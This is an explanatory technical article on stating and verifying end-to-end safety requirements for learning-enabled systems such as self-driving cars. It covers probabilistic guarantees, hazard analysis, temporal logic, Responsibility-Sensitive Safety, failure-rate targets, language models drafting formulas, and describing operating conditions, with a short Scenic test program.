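# End-to-end safety requirements for learning-enabled systems, and the evidence that they are met

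## What an end-to-end safety claim says

A learning-enabled system has at least one component that learned its behaviour from data. For a self-driving car, for example, engineers can't write down rules for recognising a truck in a camera image, so they train a neural network on labelled images and connect its output to the software that steers and brakes. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation's call for research proposals, also lists healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the fields that use such systems.

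An end-to-end safety specification states precisely what the whole system must or must not do in its environment. A component specification covers only one part, for example by limiting the error in a distance estimate. Engineers usually test the learned component by itself on a stored dataset, but whether the machine hits someone depends on how the whole system behaves.

### Why an accurate component is not enough

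*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) models a simplified car that must brake by itself when the vehicle ahead slows down. The model has three components. The perception system estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, using a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The control system turns that estimate into a throttle or brake signal, and the vehicle actuator carries out the signal. The car's speed then changes, which changes the gap and the next sensor reading. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

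A detector's accuracy carries some information about safety but leaves out a good deal. If a car's camera system places a truck two metres too close, the car brakes early, but if it places the truck two metres too far away, the car brakes late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, show a pair of predictions like this that score the same on two standard measures, overlap with the true outline and distance from the true position. They propose measures that penalise placing an object too far away. In their earlier closed-loop simulations, the usual accuracy score (mean average precision) had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, ignoring sign, while a score that included their safety measure reached 0.93.

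A planner's collision rate can improve even as its detection score gets worse. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a network that goes from camera images to a planned path, with extra weight on whichever side of each object was nearest the car. Its detection score fell slightly, from 52.43% to 51.46%, while the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a cut of about 30%. Someone choosing by detection score would have kept the version with the higher collision rate. These rates come from recorded drives, in which the planned path cannot change what the sensors pick up next, so they are not crash rates for a moving car.

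The timing of errors matters as well as their direction. Take a camera system that processes ten frames a second and misses the car ahead in 5 frames out of 1,000. It scores 99.5% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, but five in a row mean it fails to detect the car ahead for half a second. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, removed the lead vehicle from the perception output in simulated highway driving. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the car braked late and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Phantom objects instead made the car brake hard unnecessarily. Standard scores treat the two kinds of error alike, which *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also criticizes. A false alarm causes unnecessary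 braking, whereas a miss means the car has to brake harder once it detects the obstacle.

A car can also crash when its perception works perfectly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models hazards at junctions probabilistically and finds that failures of the driving policy, which decides what the car does, affect accident risk far more than perception failures do. Perception failures are rare in the model, so in most hazards the policy has correct information and the outcome depends on how it uses that information. Other failure rates could reverse that ranking, but they wouldn't remove the need to analyze the whole system. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that studying the learned component in isolation can overlook risks that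 arise from its interaction with the rest of the system, and they call for analysis of both the component and the whole system.

### The form of the claim

Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator with the following demand: the car must never get closer than *x* metres to the car in front, in at least *y*% of cases, with *z* confidence. Written out in full, a claim of this kind has five slots:

> This version of the system, in this environment, satisfies this property with at least this probability, at this confidence.

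In symbols, let $M$ be the system, $E$ a model of its environment and $\varphi$ the property. Each run of $M$ in $E$ produces a trace $\tau$, the record over time of what the system and its surroundings did. The claim is then

$$P_{\tau \sim (M,E)}(\tau \models \varphi) \;\ge\; p \quad \text{at confidence } c,$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that the trace satisfies the property.

The system $M$ is one particular build, with a specific trained network, software release and set of sensors. Retraining the network produces a different $M$, so for a fleet that receives monthly updates, "the car is safe" is a new claim every month. Vin and colleagues point out that even a small change of this sort can invalidate all the earlier analysis if engineers analysed the car as a single block.

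**The environment.** $E$ describes the situations the car may meet and how often each occurs. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. The failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on which conditions are included. Suppose a car keeps its distance in 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of wet ones. If one run in ten is wet, it fails in about 0.6% of runs overall. If four in ten are wet, the same car fails in about 2.1%. The claim must also define one run. If a run is one approach to a braking vehicle, a car that succeeds in 99.9% of runs and makes ten a day will fail about once every hundred days.

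**The property.** $\varphi$ must be either true or false for every trace, so it can be "the gap is at least two metres at every moment" but not "the car drives carefully". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, can express such properties exactly. A parked car with nothing near it also satisfies the two-metre property, so a usable specification normally requires the car to make progress on its journey as well.

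**The probability.** In the claim, $p$ is the minimum probability that the system satisfies the property, and $1-p$ is the highest failure rate allowed. Neither number measures how bad the failures are. If one run in a thousand fails, that failure could be a scratched bumper or a death, unless the property distinguishes the two.

Setting $p$ to 1 for every situation in a stated set gives a worst-case guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues consider an absolute guarantee of no failures infeasible because the environment is too uncertain, so they use a statistical one instead, $P(err(\varphi) \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$. Here $\epsilon$ limits the error and $\delta$ limits the chance that the error exceeds $\epsilon$. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for researchers on the NSF programme and others, is less dismissive of worst-case guarantees but lists several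 drawbacks. They scale poorly to large networks and need assumptions about the environment, and designing for an exaggerated worst case may make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. According to the report, probabilistic guarantees suit uncertain environments better, but they can miss rare events and they depend on a distribution of inputs that may not match the real one.

### Satisfaction probability and confidence

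The last two slots both hold percentages and are easy to confuse. Satisfaction probability describes the car, while **confidence** describes the procedure that produced the bound. Vin and colleagues call a procedure with confidence $c$ sound if, over many repetitions, at least a fraction $c$ of its lower bounds are correct.

If a car keeps its distance in all of 300 independent simulations, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it does so with a probability of at least 99%, though not that it always will. A car with a probability of exactly 99% would pass all 300 runs about one time in twenty, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, and a worse car would pass them all less often. In general, $n$ runs without a failure support a lower bound of $p = (1-c)^{1/n}$ on the probability, at confidence level $c$.

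| Runs, all without a failure | Lower bound at 95% confidence | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 3,000 | 99.90% | 99.77% |

The car and the data are the same across each row. An engineer who wants more confidence has to accept a weaker guarantee or do more runs.

In classical statistics, "95% confidence" means the long-run success rate of the method is 95%. It does not mean this particular car has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because the car either meets it or does not. A Bayesian analysis does give a probability for this car, but the analyst must first state how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test.

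Vin and colleagues conclude with 99.8% confidence that their braking car satisfies its requirement with a probability of at least 94.59%. Despite the high confidence, this bound is not reassuring, because their evidence cannot exclude failure in as many as 5.41% of runs, though the true rate may be much lower. They also note that their testing procedure is sound only for the simulated system. Confidence of this kind accounts for an unlucky sample of test runs, but not for differences between the simulator and reality, such as simulated rain that is gentler than real rain.

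### What the National Science Foundation required

NSF launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years. NSF reasoned that evaluating a learned model on a fixed test set, as researchers normally do, gives only limited assurance once the system meets unprecedented conditions, and that proving safety for all possible inputs may be impossible. It therefore expected that many guarantees would have to refer to systematically generated data from operating environments that were "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)".

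Whatever the setting, developers had to specify end-to-end guarantees "clearly and precisely" and support them with rigorous evidence, "through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof". On a plain reading, a developer may offer analysis backed by experiments, a proof, or both, but test results without analysis would not be enough.

NSF required every proposal to:

- discuss the learned components and explain why they suit the system;
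- state in plain English the notion of end-to-end safety, either mathematical (precise, unambiguous and accounting for error bounds) or empirical;
- justify why those safety properties are critical to the system;
- identify the environmental assumptions under which the properties hold;
- provide automated, semi-automated or interactive techniques for establishing the degree to which the system has the properties;
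- validate the techniques through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems, which could be small-scale ones.

Applicants had to set this out under four headings (Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation), and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. The larger grants, of $800,001 to $1.5 million, also required experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks, which is the mistake in the truck example. It also excluded work on securing systems against attackers, so the programme's definition of safety was narrower than some definitions.

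Of the five slots, the list covers the property and the environment well. NSF did not set a failure rate or confidence level, or ask applicants to tie a claim to one version of a system. The first round of awards, which NSF put at $10.9 million for eleven projects, ranged from power systems and self-driving cars to generative AI, so no single threshold would have made sense for all of them. Participants in the 2025 workshop likewise found no single concise definition of safety, and agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its context. NSF has since archived the call.

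### Verification and validation

Verification is the work of finding out whether a system meets its specification. Validation is the work of finding out whether the specification is the right one. (NSF's "Validation" heading meant something else, a trial of the applicants' own techniques.)

Evidence for verification comes in several forms. A proof shows that the property holds for every trace that a model of the system allows. Analysis based on measurements calculates how the measured errors of the components affect the whole system. Testing runs the system, in simulation or in the real world, and counts violations.

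A US rule on automatic emergency braking shows how verification and validation can differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires that a car not touch the test vehicle ahead of it in track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that the rule does not specify when or how hard the car must brake, so the requirement applies to the whole vehicle. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow for variability, for example by passing a car that succeeds in five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused.

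The refusal keeps the property strict, but a few track runs provide little evidence about the failure rate. If the runs are treated as independent, the statistical method that Vin and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence lower bound on the satisfaction probability of only about 34% for five successes in seven runs, and about 65% for seven in seven. NHTSA accepts that a standard of this kind cannot efficiently test the variability of real roads.

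Poor test results have since threatened the timetable. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of 24 November 2026, reports preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency proposes to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

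Other arguments concern validation. Carmakers had asked NHTSA to permit contact at speeds up to 10 km/h, partly because they believed an absolute ban does not serve safety, and NHTSA rejected that too. The standard already includes two tests for false activation, and the agency now wants comments and data on braking without cause and the dangers of unexpected braking. A car could pass every no-contact test and still be hit from behind because it braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and repeating the same tests would never reveal this problem. Bensalem and colleagues make the general point that an incomplete or improper specification can create a hazard even when nothing in the system malfunctions.

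## Turning a hazard into a precise requirement

Someone has to choose the property $\varphi$ before anyone can verify it. Engineers usually start from the harm they want to prevent and work towards a formula. They call the first part hazard analysis.

### From a loss to a formula

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a common hazard analysis method. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked vehicle. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Hazards differ from losses mostly in that designers can control them. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any, so the release is the hazard. Likewise, a carmaker cannot stop other drivers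 from braking suddenly, but it can control the gap its own car leaves.

Analysts then invert the hazard to get a constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep the minimum separation. For the braking car, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Result for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Loss | A person dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | The car is too close to the vehicle ahead |
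| Constraint | The car must keep a minimum gap |
| Measurable condition | The gap $d$ is at least 5 m |
| Formula | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(d \ge 5)$: the condition holds at every moment of a 30-second run |

STPA does not supply the figure of 5 metres, and choosing it is the hard part. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to use circular words such as "unsafe" in a hazard, but one of their own examples is a vehicle that "does not maintain safe distance" from obstacles, so someone still has to work out what distance is safe.

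In STPA, analysts also examine commands. They draw the system as control loops and look for four ways in which each command could cause a hazard. A car might fail to brake as the gap closes, brake on a clear road with another car close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. This search identifies unnecessary braking, which NHTSA's no-contact tests cannot reveal. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for turning such findings into requirements, some with time limits. For the car, one requirement could be that the controller shall command braking within 0.5 seconds of the gap becoming too small.

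The analysis looks at commands because a system can fail even when every part works. A later *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration set off a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the computer disabled the thrusters and the spacecraft crashed.

With a learned component, some of the causes lie in its training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore extends the control loops back into development. Its example is an emergency-braking controller that learns from rewards and penalties in simulation. Ordinary STPA finds that the controller may fail to send the correct signal. The extended version also finds that a developer may have written an incomplete reward function, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal. The extension takes more time, and some of the "requirements" it produces, such as using data augmentation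 in training, are advice to developers. They may well help, but no trace can satisfy or violate them, so they cannot serve as $\varphi$. (Researchers have also begun to use STPA on frontier AI, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).)

### What a formula can express

Participants in the 2025 NSF workshop sorted definitions of safety into three groups, according to *Science of Safe AI*. Definitions with respect to system states range from "the car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Safety with respect to adversaries means that the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Safety with respect to people depends partly on whether a system can explain its behaviour and its limits. On this view, a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe.

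Formulas about gaps and speeds belong to the first group. They cannot express whether a passenger feels safe. The workshop report lists perceived safety among what specification languages still need to capture, and it also calls for languages that can combine absolute requirements with statistical ones.

The simplest formal property requires the system's state, described by numbers such as position and speed, to stay within a set of allowed values called the safe set. "The drone never hits the ceiling" is an example. A drone that never takes off satisfies this property, so a reach-avoid property adds a destination that the drone must reach without hitting anything on the way.

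Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both safe sets and reach-avoid properties. Its main operators are $\mathbf{G}$ (always), $\mathbf{F}$ (eventually) and $\mathbf{U}$ (until). The first becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\text{safe}$, and the second becomes $\neg\text{contact}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{goal}$. LTL can also express reactions, such as $\mathbf{G}(\text{stop sign} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stopped})$. But it doesn't measure elapsed time, so a car that ran the stop sign and stopped an hour later would satisfy that formula.

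Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, write the stop-sign rule as

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stop detected} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}(v = 0)\big),$$

which gives the car $T$ seconds to come to a halt.

Probabilistic temporal logics put the tolerated failure rate inside the formula. For example, $P_{\ge 0.999}\big[\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(d \ge 5)\big]$ requires a car to keep the gap from start to finish in at least 99.9% of runs, whereas $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(P_{\ge 0.999}[d \ge 5]\big)$ requires only a 99.9% chance of keeping it at each moment. If a run has 300 moments and the failures are independent, a car could satisfy the second formula and still keep the gap throughout only about 74% of its runs. Real failures tend to cluster, which would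 raise that figure, but the second requirement is still much weaker.

### Measuring the margin

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a car that kept a gap of 5.1 metres as for one that kept 50. STL therefore also has a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For the condition $d \ge 5$, the score at each moment is $d - 5$. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

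Suppose a car records gaps of 12, 9, 7 and 8 metres, and the rule is that the gap must always be at least 5 metres. The score is

$$\min(12-5,\; 9-5,\; 7-5,\; 8-5) = \min(7, 4, 2, 3) = 2.$$

The car kept to the rule with 2 metres to spare. If the third gap had been 4 metres, the score would have been −1, a violation. Wu and Lyu count a score of exactly zero as satisfying the rule, while *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (2024) draws no conclusion from it, because its formulas can contain "more than 5" as well as "at least 5".

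Engineers can use the score to search for test runs that come ever closer to failure, or to get a controller to plan for a larger margin. But the score reflects only the worst moment, so a car that stayed 7 metres behind throughout would also score 2.

Other scores are possible, and the choice can change which car looks safer. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving objectives as a benchmark. Its score for clearance from other vehicles normally counts only the worst shortfall, but an alternative version adds up all the shortfalls. If one car comes 2 metres too close at a single moment and another comes half a metre too close at ten moments, the second does better on the worst shortfall (0.5 against 2) and the first does better on the sum (2 against 5). Neither version measures harm, but the benchmark scores collisions by the change in kinetic energy, which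 is closer to a measure of injury.

### How far is safe: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Five metres between cars is plenty in a traffic jam but far too little on a motorway, so *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates the safe distance from the cars' speeds. The model, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and formalises the duty of care in tort law. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car with traffic on every side, for example, cannot stop the others from hitting it.

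Two cars travel in the same lane, the rear car at speed $v_r$ and the front car at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $B$.

1. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and may be accelerating at a rate of up to $a$ in the meantime. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b$, and covers at most $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b$ before it stops.
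3. The front car covers $v_f^2/2B$ before it stops.

The initial gap has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}.$$

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}.$$

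The required following distance depends heavily on the assumptions. A response time of 1.5 s would raise it to about 83 metres. If the car had to allow for the vehicle in front stopping instantly, it would need 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because cautious values block traffic and optimistic ones undermine the guarantee.

The gap can still fall below the minimum, for instance when the front car starts to brake. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous from that moment, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time it may accelerate at no more than $a$. After that it must brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off again while the situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front,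 as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than $B$. The rear car starts from a safe gap, so a crash can happen only after the situation has become dangerous. The proper response then brings the car to a safe gap or a standstill without contact, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

The full model has five rules. A driver must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another. Similar calculations cover sideways distances, oncoming vehicles and junctions.

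German traffic law states much the same distance rule in words. *SanDRA* (2025) formalises it as $\mathbf{G}(\text{precedes} \rightarrow \text{keeps safe distance})$, with a distance formula that assumes the car behind does not accelerate during the response time. For the two cars above, the formula gives 35 metres, about 8 fewer than RSS. Both rules make "keep a safe distance" precise, but RSS uses more pessimistic assumptions about the car behind.

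Lawyers also had to define "generally", because the law says that drivers must "generally" keep this distance. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) gives a partial definition that leaves out convoys and speeds of 10 m/s or less. It formalises the rule in two versions, one to establish that a driver obeyed it and one to establish that a driver broke it, so some cases in between remain undecided.

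#### What critics say RSS leaves out

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the physics of RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, with support from Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They confirmed the distance formula for common situations but found several gaps.

RSS takes each car's braking ability as given, but that ability depends on the road surface, the slope and the condition of the brakes and tyres. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, leaving less to slow it. The car must also measure distances and speeds correctly, although every sensor has some error. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate minimum following distances ranging from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with good grip. Nobody would accept the larger distance on a dry summer day,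 so they propose a separate limit for each set of road conditions, which the car must then be able to recognise.

They also found that the formula can miss a collision during braking, because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with everything else as in the first example. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so with any smaller gap they collide. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues add a correction for cases where it doesn't.

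*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that other road users must also follow the rules. A driver who suddenly cuts in may leave too little room for any response. Critics also say RSS is too strict. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), the distances are deliberately conservative, so they flag many near-crashes that a car could still physically avoid. RSS is therefore a poor measure of how close a car came to crashing, though it is still a reasonable rule for driving.

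### How often the system may fail

Someone also has to choose the tolerated failure rate, and one option is to base it on human performance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at $10^{-6}$ per hour of human driving in the United States, or about one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. This baseline is easy to explain, but it averages over drunk and sober drivers, old and new cars, and city streets and motorways, so a car that drives only on quiet, dry roads should have to beat the human record on those roads.

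A second option is a fixed target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that society would accept machines that were only as safe as people, so they chose $10^{-9}$ per hour, a thousand times lower than the human rate. They were inspired by airbags and aviation standards, but gave no evidence that the public would insist on a factor of a thousand. They estimate that test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles to show that a system meets this target.

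Developers can also set stricter limits for more dangerous hazards. ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, assigns integrity levels to hazards according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Higher levels bring stricter limits on hardware failures and stricter rules for developing software. The standard deals with faults, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no faults can still make a dangerous decision.

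*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades driving situations by the response they require. When another vehicle cuts in, the situation is trivial or low-risk if the car can respond safely by braking at up to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 4.41 m/s² and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s². If the car would have to brake harder than that, the assessment treats a safe response as infeasible. Classes like these let an assessor require near-perfect results in easy situations without failing a car for a crash that no driver could have prevented.

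A target per hour then has to become a probability per run. Suppose a carmaker allows $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour from rear-end crashes, the car meets ten braking vehicles an hour, and one violation of the minimum gap in a thousand kills someone. The tolerated violation rate is

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10 \times 10^{-3}} = 10^{-5} \text{ per run},$$

so $p$ must be at least 99.999%. The carmaker is likely to know least about the one in a thousand. If the true figure were one in a hundred, $p$ would have to be 99.9999%.

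### How a precise requirement can be wrong

A formula based on gaps or braking is a proxy for harm and can give a misleading estimate of it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes a recorded drive in which a perception system missed the car ahead for 38 frames. The score for how hard the car would have had to brake reached its maximum of 10 m/s². The score for the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear was only about 0.5 m/s², equivalent to a gentle lane change. The same miss would therefore count as an emergency under a requirement based on the braking score but as minor under one based on the steering score. The paper concludes that no single score can establish that an event is safety-critical.

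Rules that make sense separately can also conflict. Wu and Lyu give the example of a car that must make way for an ambulance, never cross the centre line and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. In a narrow street it may be unable to do all three. A controller that treats every rule as absolute then finds no solution and often stops, which blocks the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis doing this in San Francisco and Austin.

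One remedy is to rank the rules, as Chang and colleagues do with a rulebook that gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of lower-priority rules. In one example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision counts for more than breaking all the other rules together. This ranking fits a case they describe, in which a Waymo car swerved almost into oncoming traffic to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it.

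Wu and Lyu object that a fixed ranking of rules prevents trade-offs that depend on the situation. Their controller keeps some rules absolute and relaxes the others by the smallest possible total amount. But that total combines different kinds of shortfall, such as metres of clearance and metres over the centre line, so someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other. A ranking is cruder but easier to check after a crash.

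The third problem is that requirements refer to things like pedestrians, while a camera delivers pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers state safety requirements in terms of objects and the relations between them. Nobody has a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. *Science of Safe AI* lists this as a limit of formal verification, which often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

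A simulator has the exact position of every pedestrian, so it can check "never touch a pedestrian" exactly. On the road, the car has only its own detector's list of pedestrians. If the detector misses someone, a check that uses this list will pass even if the car hits them. Wu and Lyu's stop-sign formula has the same weakness because it applies only when the car has detected a stop sign. A car that fails to detect the sign satisfies the formula even if it drives straight through.

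Zheng and colleagues recommend that a detector report the label "pedestrian" together with the evidence for the label, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable. The detector should also be able to output "unknown". Engineers can then write a separate requirement for the detector and test its output against human labels. This makes clear which part of the safety claim rests on measured error rates, although it does not define a pedestrian.

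### Language models as drafters

Few engineers can write temporal logic well, so researchers have tested whether language models can draft formulas from ordinary English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from software documents. Each model drafted every requirement five times, and all 450 drafts were judged by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, and about a quarter of all drafts were wrong. Stronger models have appeared since these 2025 ones, so error rates may well be lower now.

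The kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. Newcomb and Ochoa found 32 cases in which a draft left out part of the requirement, and 23 in which the formula could be true for behaviour that broke the requirement. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of drafts got it right. A typical draft amounted to "if neither condition holds, allow the override". An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this formula doesn't restrict the override when either condition holds, which is when the system should block it.

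*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model it tested picked out 98.5% of the basic facts but made mistakes combining them. For example, it treated "unless" as a simple "not" when the requirement meant "until this happens".

Software can check some properties of a draft automatically. Zheng and colleagues want every draft checked for correct syntax, consistent types, traceability to the original requirement and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. They also want proof that it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible behaviour satisfies it. The faulty override formula would pass the checks on syntax and satisfiability, because it is a coherent formula for a different rule.

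*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compares each drafted formula with a reference formula. If the two don't match exactly, a second language model judges whether they mean the same thing. That works for a benchmark, but a new requirement has no reference formula, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

Agreement between repeated drafts doesn't reliably show that a formula is correct either. GPT 5.2 had the best first-attempt accuracy of the six models but was the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same rule in different ways. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend asking the model to explain which phrase each part of the formula represents, viewing the formula as a timeline, and checking every if-then statement by hand.

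Engineers can also write a few example traces that should fail and check the formula against them. For the override rule, a single trace in which the override is on during a forbidden condition is enough to expose the error, because the faulty formula accepts it.

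## Stating the operating conditions and checking them in use

A car that needs 25 metres to stop cannot stop before hitting a wall that appears 10 metres ahead, however good its software is. No machine is safe in every conceivable situation, so every safety guarantee holds only for some environment $E$. Engineers have three main ways to describe $E$: a list of permitted conditions, a worst-case set and a probability distribution. They also need to check, while the car is driving, whether the description still fits.

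### One scenario written three ways

Suppose one car is following another along a city street. The car ahead brakes for an object in the lane, and the car behind has to brake as well.

An operational design domain describes this scenario as a list: city streets more than 80 metres from a junction, speeds up to 30 km/h, sun or rain but no snow. Such a list is easy to read. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, translate such lists into logical formulas so that a solver can check that the list is consistent and that the car's current situation lies within it. But the list does not include how often it rains, so it is not enough to calculate a probability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, point out that such a list also covers only where a vehicle may drive, not what it must do there.

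Operating conditions are harder to list for the learned component than for the whole car. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. "Rain" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", because the same shower can produce very different images. One answer is to add limits on the image itself, such as its brightness and contrast.

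A worst-case set replaces the list with ranges. Let $g$ be the starting distance in metres, $v$ the speed of the car ahead in m/s, $b$ its braking in m/s² and $w$ the weather:

$$E = \{(g,v,b,w) : 10 \le g \le 15,\; 0 \le v \le 8,\; 0 \le b \le 8,\; w \in \{\text{sun}, \text{rain}\}\}.$$

The claim is then that the car satisfies $\varphi$ for every member of the set. A single failing combination refutes it, however rarely that combination would occur. Analysts can treat perception the same way. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts by assuming that the perception network may make any mistake, then derives what the network must not do if the rest of the system is to stay safe. The paper notes that a well-trained network may perform much better than this in practice.

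For the third description, engineers can write a program that generates situations at random. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is a language for writing such programs. The program below adapts an example from the CARLA driving simulator's *Scenic* guide and adds a choice of weather. The car under test is called `ego`.

```
param map = localPath('assets/Town10_NG.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town10_NG'
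param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 9, 'HardRainNoon': 1})
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

behavior FollowAndBrake(speed, trigger):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(speed)
    interrupt when withinDistanceToAnyObjs(self, trigger):
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
obstacle = new Trash on lane.centerline
lead = new Car following roadDirection from obstacle for Range(-60, -50),
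    with behavior FollowAndBrake(8, 15)
ego = new Car following roadDirection from lead for Range(-15, -10),
    with behavior FollowAndBrake(7, 12)

require (distance to intersection) > 80
terminate after 30 seconds
```

Each car follows its lane until something is within its trigger distance, then brakes fully. In a real test, engineers would replace the simple behaviour of `ego` with their own software. `Range(-15, -10)` starts the car 10 to 15 metres behind the one ahead, with every distance equally likely. According to Scenic's *Distributions Reference*, `Discrete` picks each value in proportion to its weight, so nine runs in ten are sunny on average.

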